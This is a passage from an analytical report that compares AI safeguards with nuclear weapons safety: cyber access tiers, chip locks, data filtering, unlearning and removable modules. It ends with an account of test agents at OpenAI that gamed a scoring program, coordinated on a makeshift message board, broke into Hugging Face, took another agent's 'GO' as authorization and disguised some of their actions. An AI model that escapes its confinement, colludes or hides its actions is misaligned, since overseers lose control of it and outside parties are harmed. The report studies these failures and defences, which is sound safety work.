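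The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder.

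Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August. The update cut biology-related diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

### Checking the user as well as the request

Classifiers block requests that are routine work for security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Checking who its users are gives a company evidence that it cannot get from their requests.

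OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes an expansion, announced in April, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members who proved their identity had fewer requests refused, and the most thoroughly vetted could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive. In August OpenAI introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Blue removes the external filters from OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red provides separately trained cyber models. OpenAI measured how often the models at each level would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system.

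| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's own training must account for most of the refusals. The older cyber model still refused about two requests in five, even from researchers OpenAI had approved. These figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure how often the models agreed to help, not whether the help went to the right people.

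Anthropic expanded its own programme on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Approved users per organization |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

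Parts of this tiered access system resemble use control for nuclear weapons. Organizations in the upper two tiers must attest that they run background checks. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Anthropic offers its newest model of this kind, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organizations and individuals it has vetted.

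The nuclear two-person rule is stricter because it requires a second qualified person to be present and able to spot a wrong act. An approved tester can work alone for months, and Anthropic relies on monitoring and stored records to detect misuse. Vetting can also fail, as it did with the missile officers who cheated on their exams. A respectable firm may employ a criminal or lose control of an account.

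Anthropic can withdraw access to its model immediately, as it did in June, because customers never receive a copy. This gives it one advantage over an army, which has to recover a stolen weapon.

### Locks on weights and chips

Classifiers and identity checks run on the company's servers, outside the model, so they would not restrict a thief who copied the model's weights. Similarly, a control on a missile does not protect the warhead once someone removes it from the missile.

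Two-party control protects a model's weights by requiring a second person to approve access to them. Anthropic already uses it, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). But the two-person rule was designed for weapons that people handle only occasionally, whereas a company's servers use the weights continuously to answer customers, so people cannot approve each use. Two-party control can restrict which employees access the weights, but an attacker who takes over the servers may not need an employee's permission.

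Employees can also misuse a model without copying it, and they often have access before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends internal rules that give staff different levels of access depending on what their work requires and, potentially, their security clearance.

Chip locks are still proposals. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested requiring several parties to consent before AI chips could carry out risky training, and cited PALs as a precedent. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a more detailed design for a lock on the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control a simple operation that the chip needs in order to work. They would get permission in four steps:

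1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit stops when none is left.

Petrie prefers an allowance that runs out over a remote "off" command, because a stolen chip in a shielded room would never receive the command. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

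The design is meant to meet the hardest condition for a PAL, which is that a thief should not be able to remove the lock and keep a working weapon. Disabling most of the circuits would probably damage the chip. But anyone who stole the authorizer's signing key could unlock all of the thousands of circuits, so they are not independent safeguards. Petrie suggests dividing control of the key among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing circuits of different designs.

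The always/never problem also arises here, because the chips would eventually stop for good if the authorizer lost every copy of the key. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places and issuing licences that last for days, in case communications fail. The lock controls only who can use the chip, so a licensed chip would run a weapons project as well as a vaccine project. Petrie leaves open who should grant licences, which would be the most contentious decision in practice.

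### The case against gating

Critics of gating object first to how companies and governments choose who gets access. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the US government early access to models above a classified threshold. The European Union also claims powers to examine models, but it publishes those powers in its AI Act.

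The companies' programmes vary in openness. Anthropic publishes a long list of the evidence it wants from security firms and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI promises clear, objective criteria so that it does not decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Even with fair criteria, the companies now influence which security firms have the best tools, which is why Axios called them "kingmakers" in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

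Foreign defenders have more reason to worry. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the directive took it away within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The partial restoration of access on 26 June covered only American organizations. A hospital in Lyon may run the same vulnerable software as one in Boston, so excluding its defenders leaves it exposed while attackers keep their other tools. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting Chinese ones.

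Gating also gives a government leverage over companies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and RUSI argues that a company in that position can hardly refuse an officially voluntary request. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. A state may have good reasons to delay a dangerous model, but it can use the same power to punish a company or favour a competitor. The June directive came with no public evidence to show which of these the government was doing.

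The most practical objection is that gating cannot control models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that such models trailed the leading ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the gap in general ability at about three months. If Epoch AI's estimate also applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar cyber abilities by about November.

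A delay of that length still helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws the withheld model finds, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. It helps much less against biological weapons, because a software update cannot protect people from a new pathogen. If a developer publishes its model's weights, controls on its own servers provide no delay, because users can run the model on other computers.

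## Removing or disabling dangerous knowledge inside AI models, 2023 to 2026

Controls on a company's servers don't work on a model that people can download, so some researchers try to make the model itself less dangerous, much as the Navy changed the explosive in its bombs. If a model never learned how to alter a pathogen, no one can extract that knowledge by writing a clever prompt or stealing the weights.

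Developers pretrain a language model on a vast collection of text, then adjust it with much smaller amounts of further training. Anyone who has the model's weights can also train it further. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it takes a lot of this retraining to undo. Researchers often measure the retraining in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Many researchers remove a harmless subject such as medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models are too small to have much dangerous ability.

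### Leaving the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They worked in four steps:

1. Another language model read about 24,000 relevant scientific documents and listed their key terms.
2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms.
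3. In the strict version, the program discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier rescued some of the harmless ones late in training.
4. The team trained new models from scratch on what was left, with the same total amount of text as an unfiltered model.

The strict filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. On the harder of two versions of a test about weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and they showed no measurable loss on subjects outside biology. The team had to repair the test first, because a model could score 46 percent on its four-choice questions by always picking the longest answer. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the filter's classifier at 44 percent, which means more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

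The filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this much retraining still costs less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the test and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined the same models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, so a model that lacks the information will not necessarily be slow to regain it.

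For some specialized models, the data needed to restore removed knowledge are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained 36 percent as much skill as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99 percent as much for other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins, most of which are in public databases, restored the lost skill for less than $80 even in the largest model. The team concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

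The 2026 pretraining experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, but several compared models of different sizes to see how filtering might work at larger scale. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. It scored about at chance on two medical exams, and was slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other sciences. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

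That trend is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it continues in the largest commercial models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether they could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text.

A filtered model can still use facts it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered well. This weakness matters more for AI agents that can search the web, although a person who could find the same page gains less from the model.

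### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, and it is no help with a model that already exists. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In one widely used method, called RMU, developers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They collect one set of text on the subject to forget and another on subjects to keep.
2. They adjust the weights so that the first set produces random-looking activity inside the network.
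3. At the same time, they penalize any change in the activity that the second set produces.
4. They test the model on both kinds of subject.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared RMU, filtering, and suppression during pretraining as ways to remove medical knowledge from models of about one billion parameters. For suppression, they took one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out medical documents. The table shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct exam answers, and how much retraining it needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

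| Method | Added error in medicine | Added error in biology | Tokens of retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Before retraining, unlearning looked the most thorough. It more than tripled the added error in medicine but increased the retraining needed by only about half, and it did the most damage to biology. Suppression during pretraining lasted about 20 times as long as filtering alone. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two teams used different models, filters and definitions of recovery.

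Other experiments had similar results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which retraining recovered more than 88 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) relays the conclusion that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but it soon failed when they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same retraining. A company that adapted an "unlearned" model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

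Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped models from using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

### Models that degrade when someone retrains them

If retraining can restore dangerous knowledge, a developer might try to make retraining ruin the model. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023. They wanted to supplement access controls with a model that people could still adapt to legitimate tasks but would find hard to adapt to a harmful one.

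Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further and tried to make a model lose its general ability if an attacker trained it to give harmful answers. Training changes a model's weights in whichever direction reduces its errors. The team calculated one direction for harmful answers and another for useful ones, and measured how closely the two agreed on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite). They then trained the model to lower this number. If it reaches −1, a small step towards harmful answers is also a step away from useful ones. The team also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and made harmful answers harder to learn, so that an attacker would have to take more of these damaging steps.

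They tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They reported that the models stayed mostly harmless after light retraining and collapsed after heavy retraining, which left an attacker in a "no-win situation".

Independent tests of similar defences are less encouraging. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen ways of protecting models against harmful retraining and tested six, including two meant to make a model degrade itself. They applied each to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran 72 attacks. Every attack left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. One self-degrading model went from 0.03 to 0.52 on that scale, while its average score on general tests fell only from 57 to 50 percent, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

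The team did not test Wang and colleagues' method, so that claim of collapse may hold up better. They also found that one defence, of a different type, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model. But that model scored only 43 percent on the general tests before any attack, compared with 66 percent for the undefended version. Another defence, TAR, similarly lowers general performance. Even in the more favourable of two evaluations, *TamperBench* (2026) reports that models protected by TAR scored 24 percent on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with at least 40 percent for other defences.

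A self-degrading model resembles a nuclear weapon's weak link, because both protect people by failing. Unlike a fire, however, an attacker can look for a way around the safeguard. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender has to finish before releasing the model, while the attacker then decides how long to train. Harmful training may also make the model less useful only while its weights stay close to the released ones, so enough retraining can move them beyond the range that the developers prepared.

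A melted weak link also disables the weapon permanently, whereas an attacker who ruins a copy of a model can start again from the original file, having lost only some computing time. Self-degradation may still deter people with little money or skill. That fits Henderson's modest aim of raising costs better than it fits the idea of an inescapable trap.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering leaves everyone with the same ignorant model. A newer approach lets the model learn a dangerous subject but confines most of that learning to one part of the network, which the developer can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the technique and tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues refined it in a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, from which they wanted to remove biology:

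1. They reserved a small part of each layer of the network for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training could change only the reserved parts.
3. When it read some of the articles labelled as other subjects, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. On the remaining text, the whole network trained normally.
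5. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

The model was worse at biology than one trained on filtered data. Its performance in other areas fell slightly, a loss equivalent to wasting about 5 percent of the training computation. Restoring its biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, the same as after strict filtering, while a model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50.

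Labelling mistakes do less harm under confinement than under filtering. Once the reserved parts of the network specialize in biology, unlabelled passages about biology mostly change those parts too. If a filter misses the same passages, their content spreads through the whole network.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. Switching off a module removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering the training data would have, with little effect on the model's other knowledge. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. Because the modules also worked together, the four could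 in principle provide 16 versions.

When the team labelled only half of the training data, the modular model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 60 percent of the way through training. The model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model at 85 percent. Neither model was ignorant of the removed subjects, although general skill with language probably accounts for much of the score. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. The retraining test used only about half a million tokens, and the team expects a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. The team also measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, which does not show how well it could break into a computer.

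### What defenders lose

An insensitive bomb can keep its full effect because its booster delivers a much stronger shock than an accident usually does. Filtering and unlearning can't separate legitimate use from misuse in this way, because a vaccine designer and an attacker may need the same fact about a virus, and removing it makes the model less useful to both.

The loss also spreads to neighbouring subjects, as it did from medicine to biology. Removing only the part of a subject that attackers want would reduce the damage, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The ability to find software flaws is likely to be harder still to remove, because it depends mostly on understanding code well, and a model without that understanding would be useless as a programming assistant.

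Removable parts narrow this difference for models that a company runs on its own servers. The company could switch on the virology module for vetted laboratories and leave it off for the public, so only unapproved users would lose the ability. Leaving the module off is also stronger protection than a classifier that blocks requests about virology, because a user who got past the classifier would still reach a model without the module. This design is more like the first nuclear weapons, whose crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule, than like an insensitive bomb. The complete system is as dangerous as before, and its safety depends on who can combine the parts.

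A vetted user can still misuse the module, and a thief who copies the complete set of weights gets the module too. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models, in which the company filters the training data for everyone and lets only trusted users connect the model to a library of the removed material. This turns the model's ability to use facts from a prompt into an advantage. But a model may not use a library as well as knowledge it absorbed in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even adding the knowledge through later training may be less effective than including it in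 pretraining.

Neither arrangement helps defenders who rely on downloaded models. If the developer publishes the dangerous module, attackers can download it too. If the developer leaves it out, a hospital that runs the model on its own computers for privacy loses the module's capabilities, while an attacker with suitable data can try to train them back in.

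## Where the weapons precedent fails for general-purpose AI models

Vetting users and removing knowledge both require someone to decide which uses of a model are legitimate. Munitions engineers rarely face that decision, because their customer specifies what the weapon is for. Their methods also rely on basic facts about bombs, such as that nobody can duplicate one by copying a file and that a bomb in storage doesn't try to explode.

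*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital, hard to detect, useful for almost anything and developed largely outside government. Hatz replies that differences can be instructive too, since it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but the differences are instructive only if one can say which of them undermines which method.

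### No list of intended uses

A bomb is supposed to explode at its target after its crew releases it. Engineers can treat almost any other explosion as a mishap, and they can start looking for causes before anyone has built the bomb. A general-purpose model has no complete list of intended uses that engineers can compare events with. If it writes a persuasive letter for a scammer, it does what its user wants and what its developer forbids, so whether the harm was intentional depends on whether we go by the user's intention or the developer's.

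Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. In their account, safety deals with harm that arises "in an attempt to meet a system intent, and not the intent itself". Engineers traditionally present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular application in a defined setting. The application determines which hazards they look for and how much risk society will tolerate. Without a defined application, they have no risk limit to meet and cannot finish the list of hazards.

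Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a generic vehicle. They conclude that a high score on general tests cannot show that a model is fit for a military task such as finding targets.

Their paper is not entirely consistent about intent. Shortly afterwards they write that safety includes preventing harm "due to the system intent itself", which would make the ordinary destruction of a target a safety problem. They probably do not mean that, because they also describe military testing as a way to prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the law. MIL-STD-882E similarly counts environmental damage from planned events as a mishap. But the main argument holds on either reading, because an engineer has to know what a system is for before asking whether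 its purpose caused the harm.

One reply is to approve particular uses instead of whole models. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery proposes that the Pentagon test each model against the conditions of a specific mission and refuse any blanket certificate. This approach would also suit many civilian uses. A hospital that uses a model only to summarize patients' notes can list what might go wrong, such as the model leaving out an allergy, and measure how often each error happens.

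Bounded approval works well for organizations that deploy a model, but much less well for the company that offers it to everyone. Approval of a hospital's service, for example, does not cover the model behind it, which can still write malicious software for somebody else. Developers also sell general models partly because customers find uses the developer never considered.

Developers could instead specify outcomes that are unacceptable whatever the user's purpose. This resembles the fuze standard, which limits how often a fuze may arm before launch but does not list permitted targets. An AI developer could rule out help with releasing a dangerous pathogen without first listing every legitimate use of biology.

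Khlaaf and West object that companies' existing promises of this kind are too vague. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" means little if nobody defines a catastrophe or how rare it must be. They contrast such promises with safety integrity levels, an industrial scale whose strictest level allows a safety function to fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. Clearly defining a forbidden outcome and setting a numerical limit on how often it may occur would meet much of their objection. Two gaps would remain, because some outcomes, such as breaking into a company's network, are forbidden only without permission, and no list will include a harm that nobody has imagined.

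### Fires do not search for weak points

A failure rate is also hard to measure when people are trying to make the safeguard fail. Random testing gives an average over the conditions that the testers sampled. This average is useful for accidents as long as the sample resembles conditions in service, because accidents such as fires are not targeted at a weapon's weaknesses. It can understate the failure rate under attack, because attackers look for the conditions in which the safeguard is weakest.

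Suppose a model has two safeguards, and each fails against one in 1,000 randomly chosen attempts. If the failures are unrelated, one random attempt in a million gets past both. But suppose an attacker can tell when the first safeguard has failed, and can keep that part of the attempt while varying the rest. The attacker then needs an average of about 1,000 attempts to defeat each safeguard, or 2,000 in all. After that, the same method works every time, for anyone who learns it, until the developer fixes the weakness. Even though both measured failure rates are correct, the developer can't multiply them to estimate the risk from this attacker.

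In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warns that AI agents can combine flaws and permissions into routes that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. An engineer who draws a fault tree also looks for combinations, but relies on most of them being unlikely. An attacker, however, can deliberately cause the second failure once the first has occurred.

Weapons designers have also dealt with deliberate attack, which is why permissive action links allow only a few wrong codes. AI companies can similarly limit attempts, close suspicious accounts and avoid revealing which safeguard blocked a request. They can also repair a model on their own servers within days, whereas no army could repair thousands of fuzes that quickly. These measures don't protect a model that people run on their own computers, because nobody there is counting the attempts.

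Developers who expect attackers also hire people to attack the model before release. Khlaaf and West think these exercises are a poor substitute for testing against the requirements of a particular use, and note that the resulting safeguards have often proved brittle. The exercises can show how long skilled people needed to get past the safeguards, although a better-equipped attacker may be faster. That time is more relevant to the risk from attackers than an average over random requests, but it doesn't give a probability of failure.

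### Several safeguards in one network

The example above assumed that the two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful when both come from training the same network. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this matters. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten, the same as a single safeguard, if they always failed together.

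Weapons engineers can build each safeguard from different parts. Developers cannot easily do this inside a neural network, because the training for every safeguard adjusts the same weights. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers further trained models on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects, so a single cause had weakened restraints that earlier training was meant to build in.

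Dung and Mai assessed seven ways of training or designing a model to behave well against seven conditions that might defeat them. The table gives their judgments for five of the techniques and four of the conditions.

| Technique | Could fail if the model learns early to fake good behaviour | Could fail if abilities jump or far exceed human ones | Could fail if AI systems collude | Could fail if narrow bad training spreads |
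|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the model's answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another AI rates the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers alter the model's internal representations | Yes | No | No | No |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The last two complement each other much better, so safeguards in one network need not all fail together. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. These are theoretical judgments by two researchers, who call them exploratory and did not measure how often the techniques fail together. When they wrote, they knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading model.

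Developers can make safeguards more independent of one another by placing some outside the model. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their comparison to keep it focused, but they consider it a promising extra layer because it differs so much from the techniques they compared. A false story that gets past the model may also get past a separate classifier. A limit on which computers the model can reach does not depend on interpreting text, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

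### Theft without an empty rack

Use control depends on physical custody, but somebody who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The owner may not notice the theft, and recovering one copy does not recover the others.

An owner can miss a copy of a model even when searching its own computers. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to stop using the whole family of research models behind most of the attack. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving those models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. Weapons can be misplaced too, as when the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads in 2007, but each warhead could be in only one place at a time.

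Supporters of the nuclear comparison can point out that information escaped from the nuclear programme too. Hatz cites research by Ord on how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs. But a stolen design was useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments could guard. Several proposals Hatz reviews treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent scarce material for AI.

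The comparison with chips is only partly convincing. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, but running one takes far fewer, and businesses around the world already own suitable ones. Chip controls can therefore do more to limit who builds a powerful model than to stop a thief from using a stolen one. They do even less to limit the use of models whose developers publish the weights, and these models trail the best by only months.

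### An agent can work on its own locks

A bomb plays no part in the decision to arm it and cannot try to defeat its own locks, so the locks only have to withstand accidents and thieves. But an AI agent chooses its own steps in a long task, and these may include attempts to get past its confinement. In July 2026, hundreds of agents did this during a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what they did.

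OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment and use only one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

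They held these discussions on a message board that agents had made out of a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the main board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this work went into finding a way to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly for clues to how that program worked. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they assumed the program would also check their method. It didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

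Commentators disagree about what went wrong. Social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in Governance Intelligence, says that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that the system "followed specific instructions". He is right about the safeguards, but METR found that the instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and that agents' own reasoning identified the attack as outside their task.

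Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, blames the company. In an interview on the website of the AI Now Institute, where she now works, she says that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She considers talk of autonomous machines a convenient excuse. OpenAI's own timeline gives her considerable support. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar test, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. In July, the company did not run its usual monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests.

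The word "perfectly" is harder to defend, because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July and agents found new ones a day after the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing. One company's carelessness is therefore not the whole explanation. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Still, OpenAI could have cut the tests off from all outside networks, as it did after discovering the attack.

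### Malfunction or capable performance?

The models did not break down the way a spring or a switch does. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, explains in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, found a way to copy the hidden original and received a high reward for it.

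The incident was therefore both a capable performance and a failure, because the agents displayed the hacking ability that OpenAI wanted to measure but did so outside the limits it had set. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American. He accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the model had developed malicious goals. MIL-STD-882E applies to this case better than one might expect. Nobody planned the intrusion or wanted the damage, so it would be a mishap if the harm to Hugging Face's systems counted as damage to property. The agents' task also came with a clear statement of what they were supposed to do, which most uses of a general model lack.

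The greater difficulty is that the agents got through the barrier using the same ability that was being tested. Making an explosive more powerful does not make a bomb better at defeating its own safety mechanisms. In The National (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, compares the incident to a potent chemical that eats through its container. The comparison captures the company's responsibility, but a chemical attacks whatever it touches, while the agents searched for weak points and shared their locations with one another.

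A developer also cannot simply remove the traits responsible. OpenAI calls persistence valuable for complex work, but it found that the longer agents worked on a problem, the more likely they were to join the message board. An agent may also gain new tools or passwords as it works, while a bomb has the same capabilities on the aircraft as it had in the magazine. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), therefore wants a new assessment every time an agent's abilities change. He thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on one made at the start.

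Fuze designers avoid arming signals that the weapon can generate itself, but the agents generated something very similar. One agent paused before running unauthorized code at Hugging Face because its task did not cover an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorization and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Consulting another agent gave much less protection than the two-person rule is meant to give.

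The agents also interfered with the evidence. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, investigators could check the crew's memories against data tapes. At OpenAI, about 7 percent of the agents' records that METR examined contained actions the agents had disguised, although METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. METR had too much material to read in six days, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. That model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had been deceptive. A single flaw in the model could therefore have contributed to both the agents' behaviour and errors in the investigation.

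OpenAI responds that controls outside the agent can still contain it. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT reduced their tendency to attack computer systems, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. The company also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it obtained them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue.

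### Nobody reviews what a public model is for

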